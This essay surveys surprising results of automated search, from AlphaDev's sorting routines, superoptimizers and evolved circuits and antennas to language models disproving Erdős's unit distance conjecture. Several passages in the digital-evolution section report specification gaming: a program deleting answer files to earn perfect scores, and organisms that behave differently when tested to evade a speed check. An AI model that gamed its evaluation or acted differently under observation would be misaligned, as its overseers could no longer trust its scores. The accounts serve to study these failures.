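AlphaDev searches for programs in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) again frames the search as a one-player game, in which each move adds an instruction, such as copying a number, comparing two numbers or copying a number only if a comparison had a certain result. The network's input is the program so far and the contents of memory after running it on test inputs. The reward combines correctness on these inputs with either the program's length or its measured speed.

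For three numbers, the tests can cover every case. What a program does when it only compares and copies numbers depends on their order alone, and three numbers have 13 possible orderings, counting ties. Some of AlphaDev's other tasks were harder to check. For a routine that decodes numbers in a Google data format, the team used 80 test inputs chosen to cover common uses.

AlphaDev's sort3 routine, which sorts three numbers, uses 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Both versions follow the same four steps. After the first step, A, B and C refer to the numbers in their new positions.

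1. Compare the second and third numbers and swap them if necessary, so that B ≤ C.
2. Put the larger of A and C in the third place.
3. Take the smaller of A and C, compare it with B, and put the larger of those two in the middle.
4. Put the smallest number in the first place.

In the last step, the human version computes the minimum of A, B and C, while AlphaDev's computes only the minimum of A and B, which saves an instruction. The result is the same because the first step has already ensured that C is no smaller than B. If the input is 9, 7, 2, the first step gives A = 9, B = 2 and C = 7. The third place gets 9, the middle gets 7, and the first gets the smaller of 9 and 2.

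This shortcut takes seconds to verify, yet the human version did not use it. Engineers usually build short sorting routines from comparators, units that compare two numbers and put them in order. The human routine already used as few comparators as possible, but part of the work inside one comparator was redundant. AlphaDev found this saving partly because it searched with building blocks smaller than comparators.

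AlphaDev also reduced the routine for sorting exactly five numbers from 46 instructions to 42, but found no improvement for exactly four. It made a larger change to the routine for lists of two to four numbers. The human version counts the numbers and calls a separate routine for each length. When there are four, AlphaDev's version sorts the first three and then inserts the fourth with a simplified routine. When optimised for speed, this version took about 5% less time than the human benchmark.

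Engineers translated the routines for three, four and five numbers into C++ and added them to a widely used standard library. Sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five numbers but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000, because long sorts call the short routines many times but also do much other work. Fewer instructions can't explain most of the 70% speedup, since the library's version for five numbers had 43 instructions, only 7% fewer than the human benchmark. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the speedup partly to the new shortcut and partly to avoiding branches (points where the processor must choose which instructions to run next), which the human benchmark routines already did.

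The team also tested a simpler search, which makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that improve it. Starting from nothing, this search failed to find the best programs for three, four or five numbers, even with at least as much computation as AlphaDev. It matched AlphaDev on all three, with less computation, when it started from a good human routine. For these short routines, the simpler search with a good starting point could therefore replace the learned search.

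On programs with branches, AlphaDev found faster solutions than the random search, even when the random search started from a good program. AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, compared with up to 31 trillion for the random search. But AlphaDev optimised for speed directly, while the random search used program length as a stand-in because timing every program would have taken too long. AlphaDev's advantage may therefore come partly from a better evaluator.

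### Trying every program

Computers were finding surprising short programs long before AlphaDev. Massalin's 1987 paper *Superoptimizer* described a program that tries every sequence of instructions up to a given length and returns the shortest one that computes a given function. The paper reports "startling programs" full of convoluted manipulations that looked little like the code people had written for the same functions. Human habits could influence this search only through the choice of which instructions to include.

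Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, gives one of Massalin's examples, a program that reports whether a number is negative, zero or positive as −1, 0 or 1. The obvious way is to test the number and branch. The superoptimizer found three instructions with no branches:

| Instruction | Effect | Negative | Zero | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cwd` | sets dx to −1 if the number is negative, otherwise 0 | dx = −1 | dx = 0 | dx = 0 |
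| `neg ax` | negates the number and sets a carry bit unless it is zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| `adc dx, dx` | adds dx to itself, plus the carry | dx = −1 | dx = 0 | dx = 1 |

Massalin made the search practical by quickly testing each candidate on a sample of inputs. Cox explains that sequences that pass are usually right but not guaranteed to be, so a person has to check them. *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (Granlund and Kenner, 1992) applied this kind of search to compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. Such sequences are no longer unusual once compilers routinely produce them.

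The number of candidates in an exhaustive search grows exponentially with program length. If each position has 100 possible instructions, searching programs one instruction longer takes 100 times as much computation. The length that exhaustive search can cover therefore grows only with the logarithm of the compute budget, much like the surprisal that tree search and repeated sampling can reach.

In return, exhaustive search can prove that no shorter program exists. Mankowitz and colleagues used it to show that sort3 needs at least 17 instructions of the kinds they allowed. They had to rule out roughly $10^{32}$ programs, equivalent to about 100 choices at each of 16 positions, which took more than three days even with shortcuts. The routine for sorting four numbers has 28 instructions. At about 100 choices per position, ruling out every 27-instruction program would mean covering about $10^{54}$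 programs, which the team considered infeasible.

More search can therefore never shorten AlphaDev's sort3 routine under the same rules. It might still find a different routine with 17 instructions, or a faster one, since the shortest routine is not always the fastest. Matrix multiplication has few proofs of this kind. The method with the fewest multiplications for 2×2 matrices has to be Strassen's or a version of it, but nobody knows whether 3×3 matrices can be multiplied with fewer than 23 multiplications.

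Even if 23 multiplications is the minimum for 3×3 matrices, searches could keep finding unfamiliar methods that use 23. The 64,000 methods that Kauers and Moosbauer reached by random walks do not include all of the 17,000 that Kauers, Marijn Heule and Martina Seidl had found earlier with logic solvers. Searches must eventually run out of new methods, at least modulo 2, because each method combines 23 simple terms and only about 133 million such terms are possible.

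## Surprising solutions from digital evolution and automated hardware design

Artificial evolution works much like the random search that matched AlphaDev on short sorting routines, but with a population of candidates. Each candidate has a genome, a string of bits or numbers that encodes a design. A fitness function scores every candidate, and selection gives the high scorers more offspring. Each offspring gets a copy of its parent's genome with a few random changes, called mutations, and many systems also combine the genomes of two parents. The cycle repeats, often for thousands of generations.

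Most of these searches start from random genomes and learn nothing from human designs. Their prior comes from the encoding, because kinds of design that many genomes produce turn up more often than kinds that few produce. Only the fitness function and any limits built into the genome tie the results to what the researchers want. An engineer judging a robot applies dozens of requirements without thinking about them, but a fitness function contains only the ones that somebody wrote down.

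### Loopholes, simulator errors and valid surprises

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers whose evolutionary programs surprised them. The table sorts six of these accounts by the source of the surprise.

| Source of surprise | Task | What evolved | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole | Move quickly over the ground | Tall, stiff creatures that fell over | Speed has to come from active movement |
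| Loophole | Repair a faulty sorting program | A program that always returned an empty list | The output contains the numbers that went in |
| Simulator error | Stop a landing aircraft gently | Braking forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero | Forces stay small enough for the program to store |
| Simulator error | Find a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at a single point | The energy model holds at every distance |
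| Valid design | Walk without the feet touching the ground | A robot on its back, walking on its elbows | A legged robot needs its feet to walk |
| Valid design | Drive towards a light | Robots that spun their way to it | The textbook steering method is the natural solution |

Karl Sims evolved the falling creatures in 1994. He scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds, which a tall body could raise by toppling over. He closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed. The tests for the sorting program checked only whether its output was in order, so an empty list passed. In another trial of the same repair system, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which every candidate in the population received a perfect score.

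The physicists who supplied the carbon model corrected it so that atoms could not overlap. The next run produced another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues classify this case as a badly specified fitness function, although the fault lay in the physics model. Fitness function errors and simulator errors overlap when the simulator helps compute the score, because it is then part of the evaluator.

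Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built the spinning robots as physical machines with two wheels and two light sensors. In the textbook design, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, which turns the robot towards the light. This works only if the connections are carefully balanced, so few genomes produce it, whereas spinning works with a very wide range of connection strengths. Spinning also worked better at high motor speeds and was less affected by small differences between robots.

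The spinner was therefore a much more likely solution under this encoding than the textbook design. An evolved design that has high surprisal for an engineer can still be probable under the search's own prior, in which case even a weak search is likely to find it.

### A chip that used more than its wiring

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose components and connections a computer can reconfigure. He avoided simulator errors by measuring each circuit as it ran on the chip instead of simulating it.

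The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Ideally the output would be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson gave the circuit a 10×10 corner of the chip's cells, with no clock or external parts. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the input lasts about 100,000 times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

A genome of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The population had 50 members, and each offspring had 2.7 mutated bits on average. To score a circuit, the program played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, then compared its average output voltage for the two tones. Each test took about five seconds, so the roughly 250,000 tests over 5,000 generations took two to three weeks on an ordinary desktop PC. They covered a tiny fraction of the roughly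 $10^{542}$ possible genomes.

Some choices in the fitness function mattered a great deal. In earlier attempts, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and evolution failed because small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to calibrate the function so that a circuit that copied its input to its output scored zero, because populations otherwise got stuck on that useless design.

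The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the circuit switched between two steady voltages almost perfectly, and the last rare errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then looked for the largest set of cells that he could fix at constant values without harming the circuit. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Fixing most of them had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a slight delay, but fixing one severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis suggested that an analogue property of the chip, possibly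 stray capacitance, changed the delays inside the circuit according to the input frequency.

Digital designers follow strict rules about timing and feedback to keep such effects from mattering. Thompson deliberately left those rules out, so the search could use any property of the silicon that raised the score.

### How the chip behaved outside its tests

Thompson reports that the circuit worked perfectly over the whole 10 °C range that occurred during evolution, centred on about 31 °C. At 43 °C, the output for the high tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5 °C the output for the low tone had the opposite fault. Accounts of this experiment often make the circuit sound more fragile than it was. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write that it worked only in the lab's specific temperature conditions.

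The circuit also worked on tones that were not used during its evolution. Its output was steadily high for every frequency Thompson tried above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for every one below 1.6 kHz, a comfortable margin around both test tones. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered completely.

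No one could have predicted any of this from the tests. Every circuit ran in the same corner of the same chip, so a circuit that relied on that corner's quirks could get the same score as one that would work anywhere, and selection would not favor either. The temperature varied slightly during the experiment, and the evolved circuit was reliable within that range.

Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. The chips can run in parallel, so this would not slow the search. He warned that the approach might not work, since the tests could never cover every combination of conditions.

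### The oscillator that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio*, by Bird and Layzell, describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The circuit was supposed to reach 25,000 cycles per second using ten transistors and no capacitors, which normally set the timing. The transistors were on a board of programmable switches, so every candidate was again a physical circuit.

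A random network of transistors almost never oscillates. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, the search made no progress, so he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. The fitness was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\Big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\Big)$$

for frequencies above 60 Hz, and simply $a$ below that. Here $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency over 20 samples, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of those samples, and $k$ is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency. The 60 Hz limit kept circuits from scoring by picking up the hum of the British mains supply, which is at 50 Hz.

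Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They appeared to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, connected to an open switch, which had an extremely high resistance. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone's hand came near.

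The 20 samples were 100 microseconds apart, so each test covered about two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. A radio signal could easily stay steady for that long. Layzell had anticipated one outside signal and ruled it out, but the fitness function scored a circuit the same whether it generated a signal or received it.

Even the real oscillators depended on their specific components and surroundings. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on a path to ground through the oscilloscope measuring them, and they failed when Layzell disconnected it.

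Bird and Layzell are enthusiastic about the radio because the search produced a sensor that nobody had planned. They argue that this could not happen in a simulation, since its programmer has to decide in advance what a circuit can detect. Thompson's chip differs from Go, where the rules fix both the legal moves and their consequences. The chip's 1,800 bits fix the list of possible circuits, but nobody had a complete account of what each one would do.

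### An evolved antenna that flew

The antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission also looked strange, but it worked in its intended environment. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved it for three small satellites of about 25 kg each. The antenna had to fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide, weigh less than 165 g, and send and receive well at two frequencies across a range of angles.

They first chose a general type of antenna, with four identical wire arms, and evolved the shape of one arm. The genome was a short construction program with instructions such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". An electromagnetic simulator computed how each antenna would perform. The fitness function multiplied together penalties for poor electrical matching, weak signal strength and the number of angles at which the signal fell below the required minimum.

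While the first evolved antenna was going through flight tests, NASA changed the satellites' orbit. The new orbit required a usable signal straight ahead of the antenna, where any design with four symmetric arms has a blind spot. The first antenna met its original specification, but no further search among four-arm designs could have met the new one. The team switched to a single bent wire without branches, revised the fitness function, and had a new prototype within a month.

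The new antenna passed tests in a radio test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and launched on 22 March 2006. Linden and colleagues describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a contractor's conventionally designed pair. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, compared with five for the conventional one.

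This case differs from Thompson's chip in three ways. The engineers restricted the search to a kind of antenna they knew how to simulate. The requirements covered the angles and frequencies the satellites would use. The final measurements of the unfamiliar shape were independent of the search and covered the conditions that mattered, so an error in the simulator would probably have shown up in the chamber.

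### Newer chips, antennas and detectors

Engineers now often call this kind of work inverse design, because they specify the behaviour they want and search for a structure that produces it. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to chips for future wireless networks, which otherwise take years of human expertise to design. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes the usual approach as picking a layout of standard elements and then adjusting it, whereas inverse design drops the standard layout.

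*Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, by Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, divides a surface into small pieces so that the search can form almost any shape, and lists "non-intuitive designs" among its aims. Much of the designs' unfamiliarity therefore comes from removing the template. A much larger search that kept the template would return only familiar-looking structures with better dimensions.

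*Generative Deep-Learning Design of Single- and Dual-Polarized Four-Port MIMO Antennas* (2026) combines this approach with artificial evolution. A neural network learns to predict the electrical behaviour of a pixel pattern between 5 and 8 GHz, and a genetic algorithm searches for patterns that the network scores highly. Scoring a candidate with the network takes little computation, but a high score is only a prediction until someone fully simulates the antenna and then measures a real one. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* describes a method that goes a step further towards hardware by combining inverse design with 3D printing. Its inventors applied the method to a microwave power splitter.

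The most ambitious recent designs exist only in simulation. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for new layouts of lasers and mirrors that could detect ripples in spacetime. Ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million ways. To avoid searching these layouts one at a time, they described one large grid of mirrors and beamsplitters with adjustable settings. A mirror set to let nearly all light through is effectively absent, so changing the settings changes the layout. A 3×3 grid has up to 187 adjustable settings.

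Krenn and colleagues' program ran about a thousand optimisations in parallel, favoured the better designs as starting points and removed elements that had no effect. It used roughly 1.5 million hours of processor time and found 50 designs that outperform LIGO Voyager, a planned detector, in simulation. Before the comparison, the researchers optimised Voyager's settings for each target, so the new designs' remaining advantage has to come from their layout.

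For neutron star collisions, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. It would detect collisions 4.1 times as far away, and so across about 69 times the volume of space, which is why the team estimates that it might observe 68.7 times as many. The estimate leaves out thermal noise, which the team analyses separately, and assumes that engineers could build the detector as simulated.

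The search included practical limits, including ones on laser power and mirror quality. It also scored each design at 100 frequencies, because fewer often led to what Krenn and colleagues call pathological solutions. Presumably a design could perform well at the sampled frequencies and badly between them, much as Layzell's circuits performed well for two milliseconds.

The physicists could explain several of the best designs. Many share an L-shaped arrangement in which lasers enter at the ends of the two arms. In the standard design, a single laser enters at the corner and its light is split between the arms. The new arrangement looks unusual but responds to a gravitational wave in the same way, and it can use two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser.

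### Did more search make the designs stranger?

These cases give little support to the idea that strangeness comes mainly from search power. Thompson's search compared about 250,000 candidates, while AlphaDev examined up to 12 million. The detector search used around 3,000 times as many computer-hours as Thompson's, yet physicists can explain several of the detectors, and the core of Thompson's circuit remains partly unexplained. Thompson's circuits could use any physical effect in the silicon, whereas the simulated detectors were limited to the physics in the simulator.

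Many of the surprises also appeared early in the search. The aircraft-braking program produced near-perfect scores almost immediately, though its author had expected the task to take many generations. This suggests that the loophole was easy to find.

Suppose one random design in 1,000 exploits a loophole and one in a million does the job as intended. A search that tries 5,000 independent designs has a 99.3% chance of finding the loophole and a 0.5% chance of finding the intended solution. One that tries 5 million will almost certainly find both. It will then return the intended solution, the more ordinary design, if that scores higher, and the same loophole if not. Evolution builds on earlier candidates instead of drawing them independently, so the real probabilities would differ, but a larger search could still produce either result.

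Some cases suggest that a longer search finds subtler exploits. Charles Ofria, who studies self-copying digital organisms, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He paused each new mutant, measured its speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Because the test inputs never varied, organisms evolved that stopped copying whenever they received those inputs. Ofria then randomised the inputs. Organisms next evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test by luck and copied faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each family line.

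Each correction removed the easiest exploit, and continued evolution found another that was harder to foresee. This is decent evidence that a search under pressure will go beyond the first loophole. But the test changed between stages, so the case doesn't show what more search alone would do.

The collection can't show this either, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and picked 32 from 90 submissions. It doesn't report how often searches produce surprises, so it can't be used to compare small searches with large ones. One of its four groups even consists of results that surprised people by resembling nature, such as soft robots that crawl like inchworms. Layzell's experiment is more informative than most because Bird and Layzell report all 20 runs, half of which produced what he had asked for.

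A test that changed only the search budget would still have to specify which part of a design to compare. In Thompson's single run, the circuit's output first grew stranger and then became exactly what a digital designer would want, while its internals remained bizarre.

The detector search also shows why it is hard to tell when a search has levelled off. It improved in jumps, with long stretches of almost no progress before the program found a new strategy and refined it. Someone who stopped the search during one of those stretches could easily have concluded that it would find no better strategies.

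### Rewarding novelty directly

All of these searches reward performance, and unfamiliar designs are a by-product. Kenneth Stanley got the idea of rewarding unfamiliarity itself from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing which ones should reproduce. He was breeding pictures of an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make.

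Stanley and Joel Lehman turned this into novelty search, an algorithm that ignores the goal and selects the candidates whose behaviour differs most from what has come before. In 2011, they tested it on simulated robots that had to find their way through mazes. A conventional algorithm scored each robot by how close it finished to the exit, while novelty search scored it by how far it finished from where other robots had, including an archive of earlier ones. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded far more often. The figures usually quoted are 39 of 40 runs, against 3 of 40.

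The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit. A robot stuck in one scores better on distance to the exit than a robot that has started on the longer route around, so conventionally selecting for distance fills the population with stuck robots. Under novelty search, a dead end no longer scores well once several robots have finished there. The population moves on to unvisited places and eventually reaches the exit.

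The improvement came from changing the selection rule rather than from using more computation. It also depended on the maze's walls, which limit the number of places a robot can visit, so a search for new places is likely to reach the exit. In an open field, robots could keep being rewarded for novelty by wandering further away.

Quality-diversity methods combine the two kinds of reward by keeping the best candidate of each type. MAP-Elites, one of the best known, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and stores the highest-scoring candidate found for each cell. It creates new candidates by mutating stored ones, so a poor design that survives because its type is unusual can lead to a good design of another type. AlphaEvolve's archive has a similar purpose.

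The elbow-walking robot came from MAP-Elites. Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury. They described each gait by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and searched for the fastest gait for every combination of fractions. If each fraction had five possible levels, there would be $5^6$, or 15,625, combinations. One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground, and the team expected to find no gait for it. The search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. A search for the single fastest gait would have kept this one only if it beat all the others.

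When the real robot was damaged, it tried gaits from the collection and in under two minutes found one that still worked. The candidate gaits came from simulation, but the choice among them was based on trials with the damaged robot.

A quality-diversity search can keep finding better designs for a long time, but the grid it uses to sort designs limits how many new types it can find. Once every reachable cell is full, more computation only improves the designs already there. To find more novelty of the kind the search measures, someone has to add a dimension to the grid or divide the existing ones more finely.

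## Language models on open mathematical problems

A language model can propose any mathematical argument it can write down, so it isn't limited by a grid as a quality-diversity search is. Some of these arguments can be written in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. In 2026, language models began to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Their proofs are a good place to check whether stronger systems produce less familiar ideas.

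### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives many more if its spacing is well chosen. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways (4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24²). Counting reflections, a point far from the edge of a grid therefore has 32 others at a distance of √1,105, and the grid can be shrunk until that distance is 1. Multiplying 1,105 by another suitable prime doubles the number of points at the chosen distance, but requires a larger grid.

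Erdős showed that n points in a square grid can give at least $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs exactly 1 apart, for some positive constant c. The exponent slowly approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that, for any fixed ε above zero, every sufficiently large set of n points has fewer than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs. According to OpenAI, the prevailing belief since then had been that square grids were essentially optimal.

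On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points in the plane with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs at distance 1. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof, which its nine authors personally checked, and each author's assessment of the result.

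### From the grid to number fields

A grid point (a, b) can be written as the complex number a + bi. Numbers of this form, with a and b whole, behave much like ordinary integers and even have their own primes. They belong to one of the simplest number fields, which are number systems made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. Larger fields have their own integers, which form a lattice (a regular grid) in a space of many dimensions. The disproof uses these lattices in four steps:

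1. Choose a field whose lattice lies in a space with f complex coordinates, and which has many elements of absolute value exactly 1 in every coordinate.
2. Take all the lattice points inside a window of fixed width.
3. Keep only one coordinate of each point. This places the points in the plane, and no two land in the same spot.
4. Adding one of the special elements to a lattice point moves its image in the plane by exactly 1, so each special element gives most points deep inside the window another partner.

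Suppose the window holds n points, where n is at most $A^f$, and the points have at least $B^f$ partners on average, with A and B fixed and B greater than 1. Then the average number of partners is at least $n^{\log B/\log A}$, a fixed power of n, however large f becomes.

It is hard to find fields that keep A and B fixed as f grows, because in most sequences the lattice points spread out too thinly. Golod and Shafarevich had constructed infinite towers of fields that avoid this, and other mathematicians had used them for error-correcting codes and sphere packing. Alon and colleagues trace the step that produces the special elements to an idea recorded by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. They call letting f grow without limit a novel ingredient of the model's argument.

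Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people would probably have missed this. The natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to fix a larger field and widen the window. He calculates that this recovers Erdős's bound with any field, so nothing suggests that the field matters. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

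### Why small cases could not have revealed it

In the version that Alon and colleagues published, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) tightened every step and raised the exponent to about 1.014.

Even this improved construction starts with sets far too large for a computer to list. The smallest field in Sawin's proof gives a set of at most about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ points. At that size, his formula guarantees about $10^{27{,}600}$ partners per point, while an ordinary grid has roughly $10^{90{,}000}$. By the same rough arithmetic, the guaranteed number exceeds the grid's only at around $10^{10^{21}}$ points. The formula gives a minimum, so the construction may overtake the grid earlier, but no experiment with actual points would have given any sign of this.

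A program like AlphaEvolve that scored point sets by counting their unit distances would therefore have given this construction no advantage at any size it could test. The model found it by reasoning about an infinite family of sets. A search that can evaluate only finite examples would have strengthened the mistaken belief that grids are best, and more computation would have strengthened it further.

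### How surprising was the disproof?

Timothy Gowers, who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

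Gowers also proposes a way to measure how far a proof lies from what experts know, based on the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is about $2^k + t$, since an expert without hints could try all $2^k$ possible series. This resembles surprisal, with a community of experts supplying the reference distribution. The hint "Look for a counterexample" would be worth one bit if experts thought proof and disproof equally likely, and 5.6 bits if they gave disproof a 1 in 50 chance.

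Gowers thinks the whole series of hints would be fairly short. The other hints would be to generalise Erdős's grid, then to let the fields grow while keeping the primes involved small. He suspects that the hints for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of the related distinct distances problem would be quite a bit longer, though he concedes he is "speculating wildly."

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, was very surprised by the result, but less so once he learned that it was a counterexample and a natural but difficult generalisation of the original grid. A human would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with number fields and know the relevant theory. Few people met all four conditions. He thinks mathematicians learned something about the problem from the result, but notes that it introduced no powerful new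 geometric tools.

Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. He suggests that specialists may have missed it because they were fixed on the wrong belief or lacked the necessary number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one, but nobody had a reason to do so.

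Arul Shankar disagrees with readings that play down the models' achievements more, and credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". He bases this partly on the model's written reasoning, most of which consists of attempts to build a counterexample, covering a wide range of approaches before settling on number fields. However, Scientific American reports that outside experts saw only an edited version of this reasoning.

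### Recombination or new ideas?

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao described a spectrum of "contamination" by earlier literature. At one end, the model reproduces an existing solution. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive credited GPT-5 in October 2025 with solving ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions in the literature. Tao observed in January 2026 that, among Erdős problems solved with AI, those with greater AI involvement tended to have simpler solutions. Bloom considers many of the problems solved by AI obscure and their solutions only slight modifications of well-known techniques. He considers the unit distance problem one of the clear exceptions.

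The unit distance disproof lies towards the recombination end. It relies heavily on existing number theory, but nobody had successfully applied that theory to this problem. In Boden's terms it looks like a new and improbable combination. It was also more than a random surprise, because others could reuse it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that related techniques solved other important problems within a few days.

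The argument resumed in August, when OpenAI published ten more results from a model called Astra. One was a non-sofic group, meaning a group (an algebraic description of symmetry) that finite shufflings cannot approximate. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. The magazine attributes the result to superhuman patience in assembling pieces rather than a profound intellectual leap. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary."

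Gowers questions whether this result overturned an expectation. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that he doubts many experts strongly believed all groups were sofic. Another of the August results, a lower bound in Ramsey theory (the study of unavoidable patterns), confirmed a weak expectation for Gowers. A result can be unprecedented and still have low surprisal for experts in the subject.

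The First Proof project tests AI models on unpublished problems that mathematicians have already solved. Scientific American reports that experts who graded the answers similarly found the models particularly good at finding obscure references and trying familiar techniques in new settings.

"Recombination" covers a wide range, though. Most human proofs also combine known techniques, and a sequence of familiar steps can be very hard to find. The dispute is partly about where in that range a result starts to count as "new", and more evidence about what the models did won't settle that.

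### FrontierMath Erdős

OpenAI chose which successes to announce, so it is hard to tell how often its models fail. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that the company had also tried other major problems without success.

In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI released a more systematic test, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean without human help or internet access, though it could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

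A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a correct argument counts only if the model can also express it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance disproof as an example. The original proof was 18 pages long, and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it includes a derivation of a deep result missing from Lean's library.

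### What more spending found

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
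| 126: primes dividing sums of pairs | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs with many edges | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates of graphs that avoid a given pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

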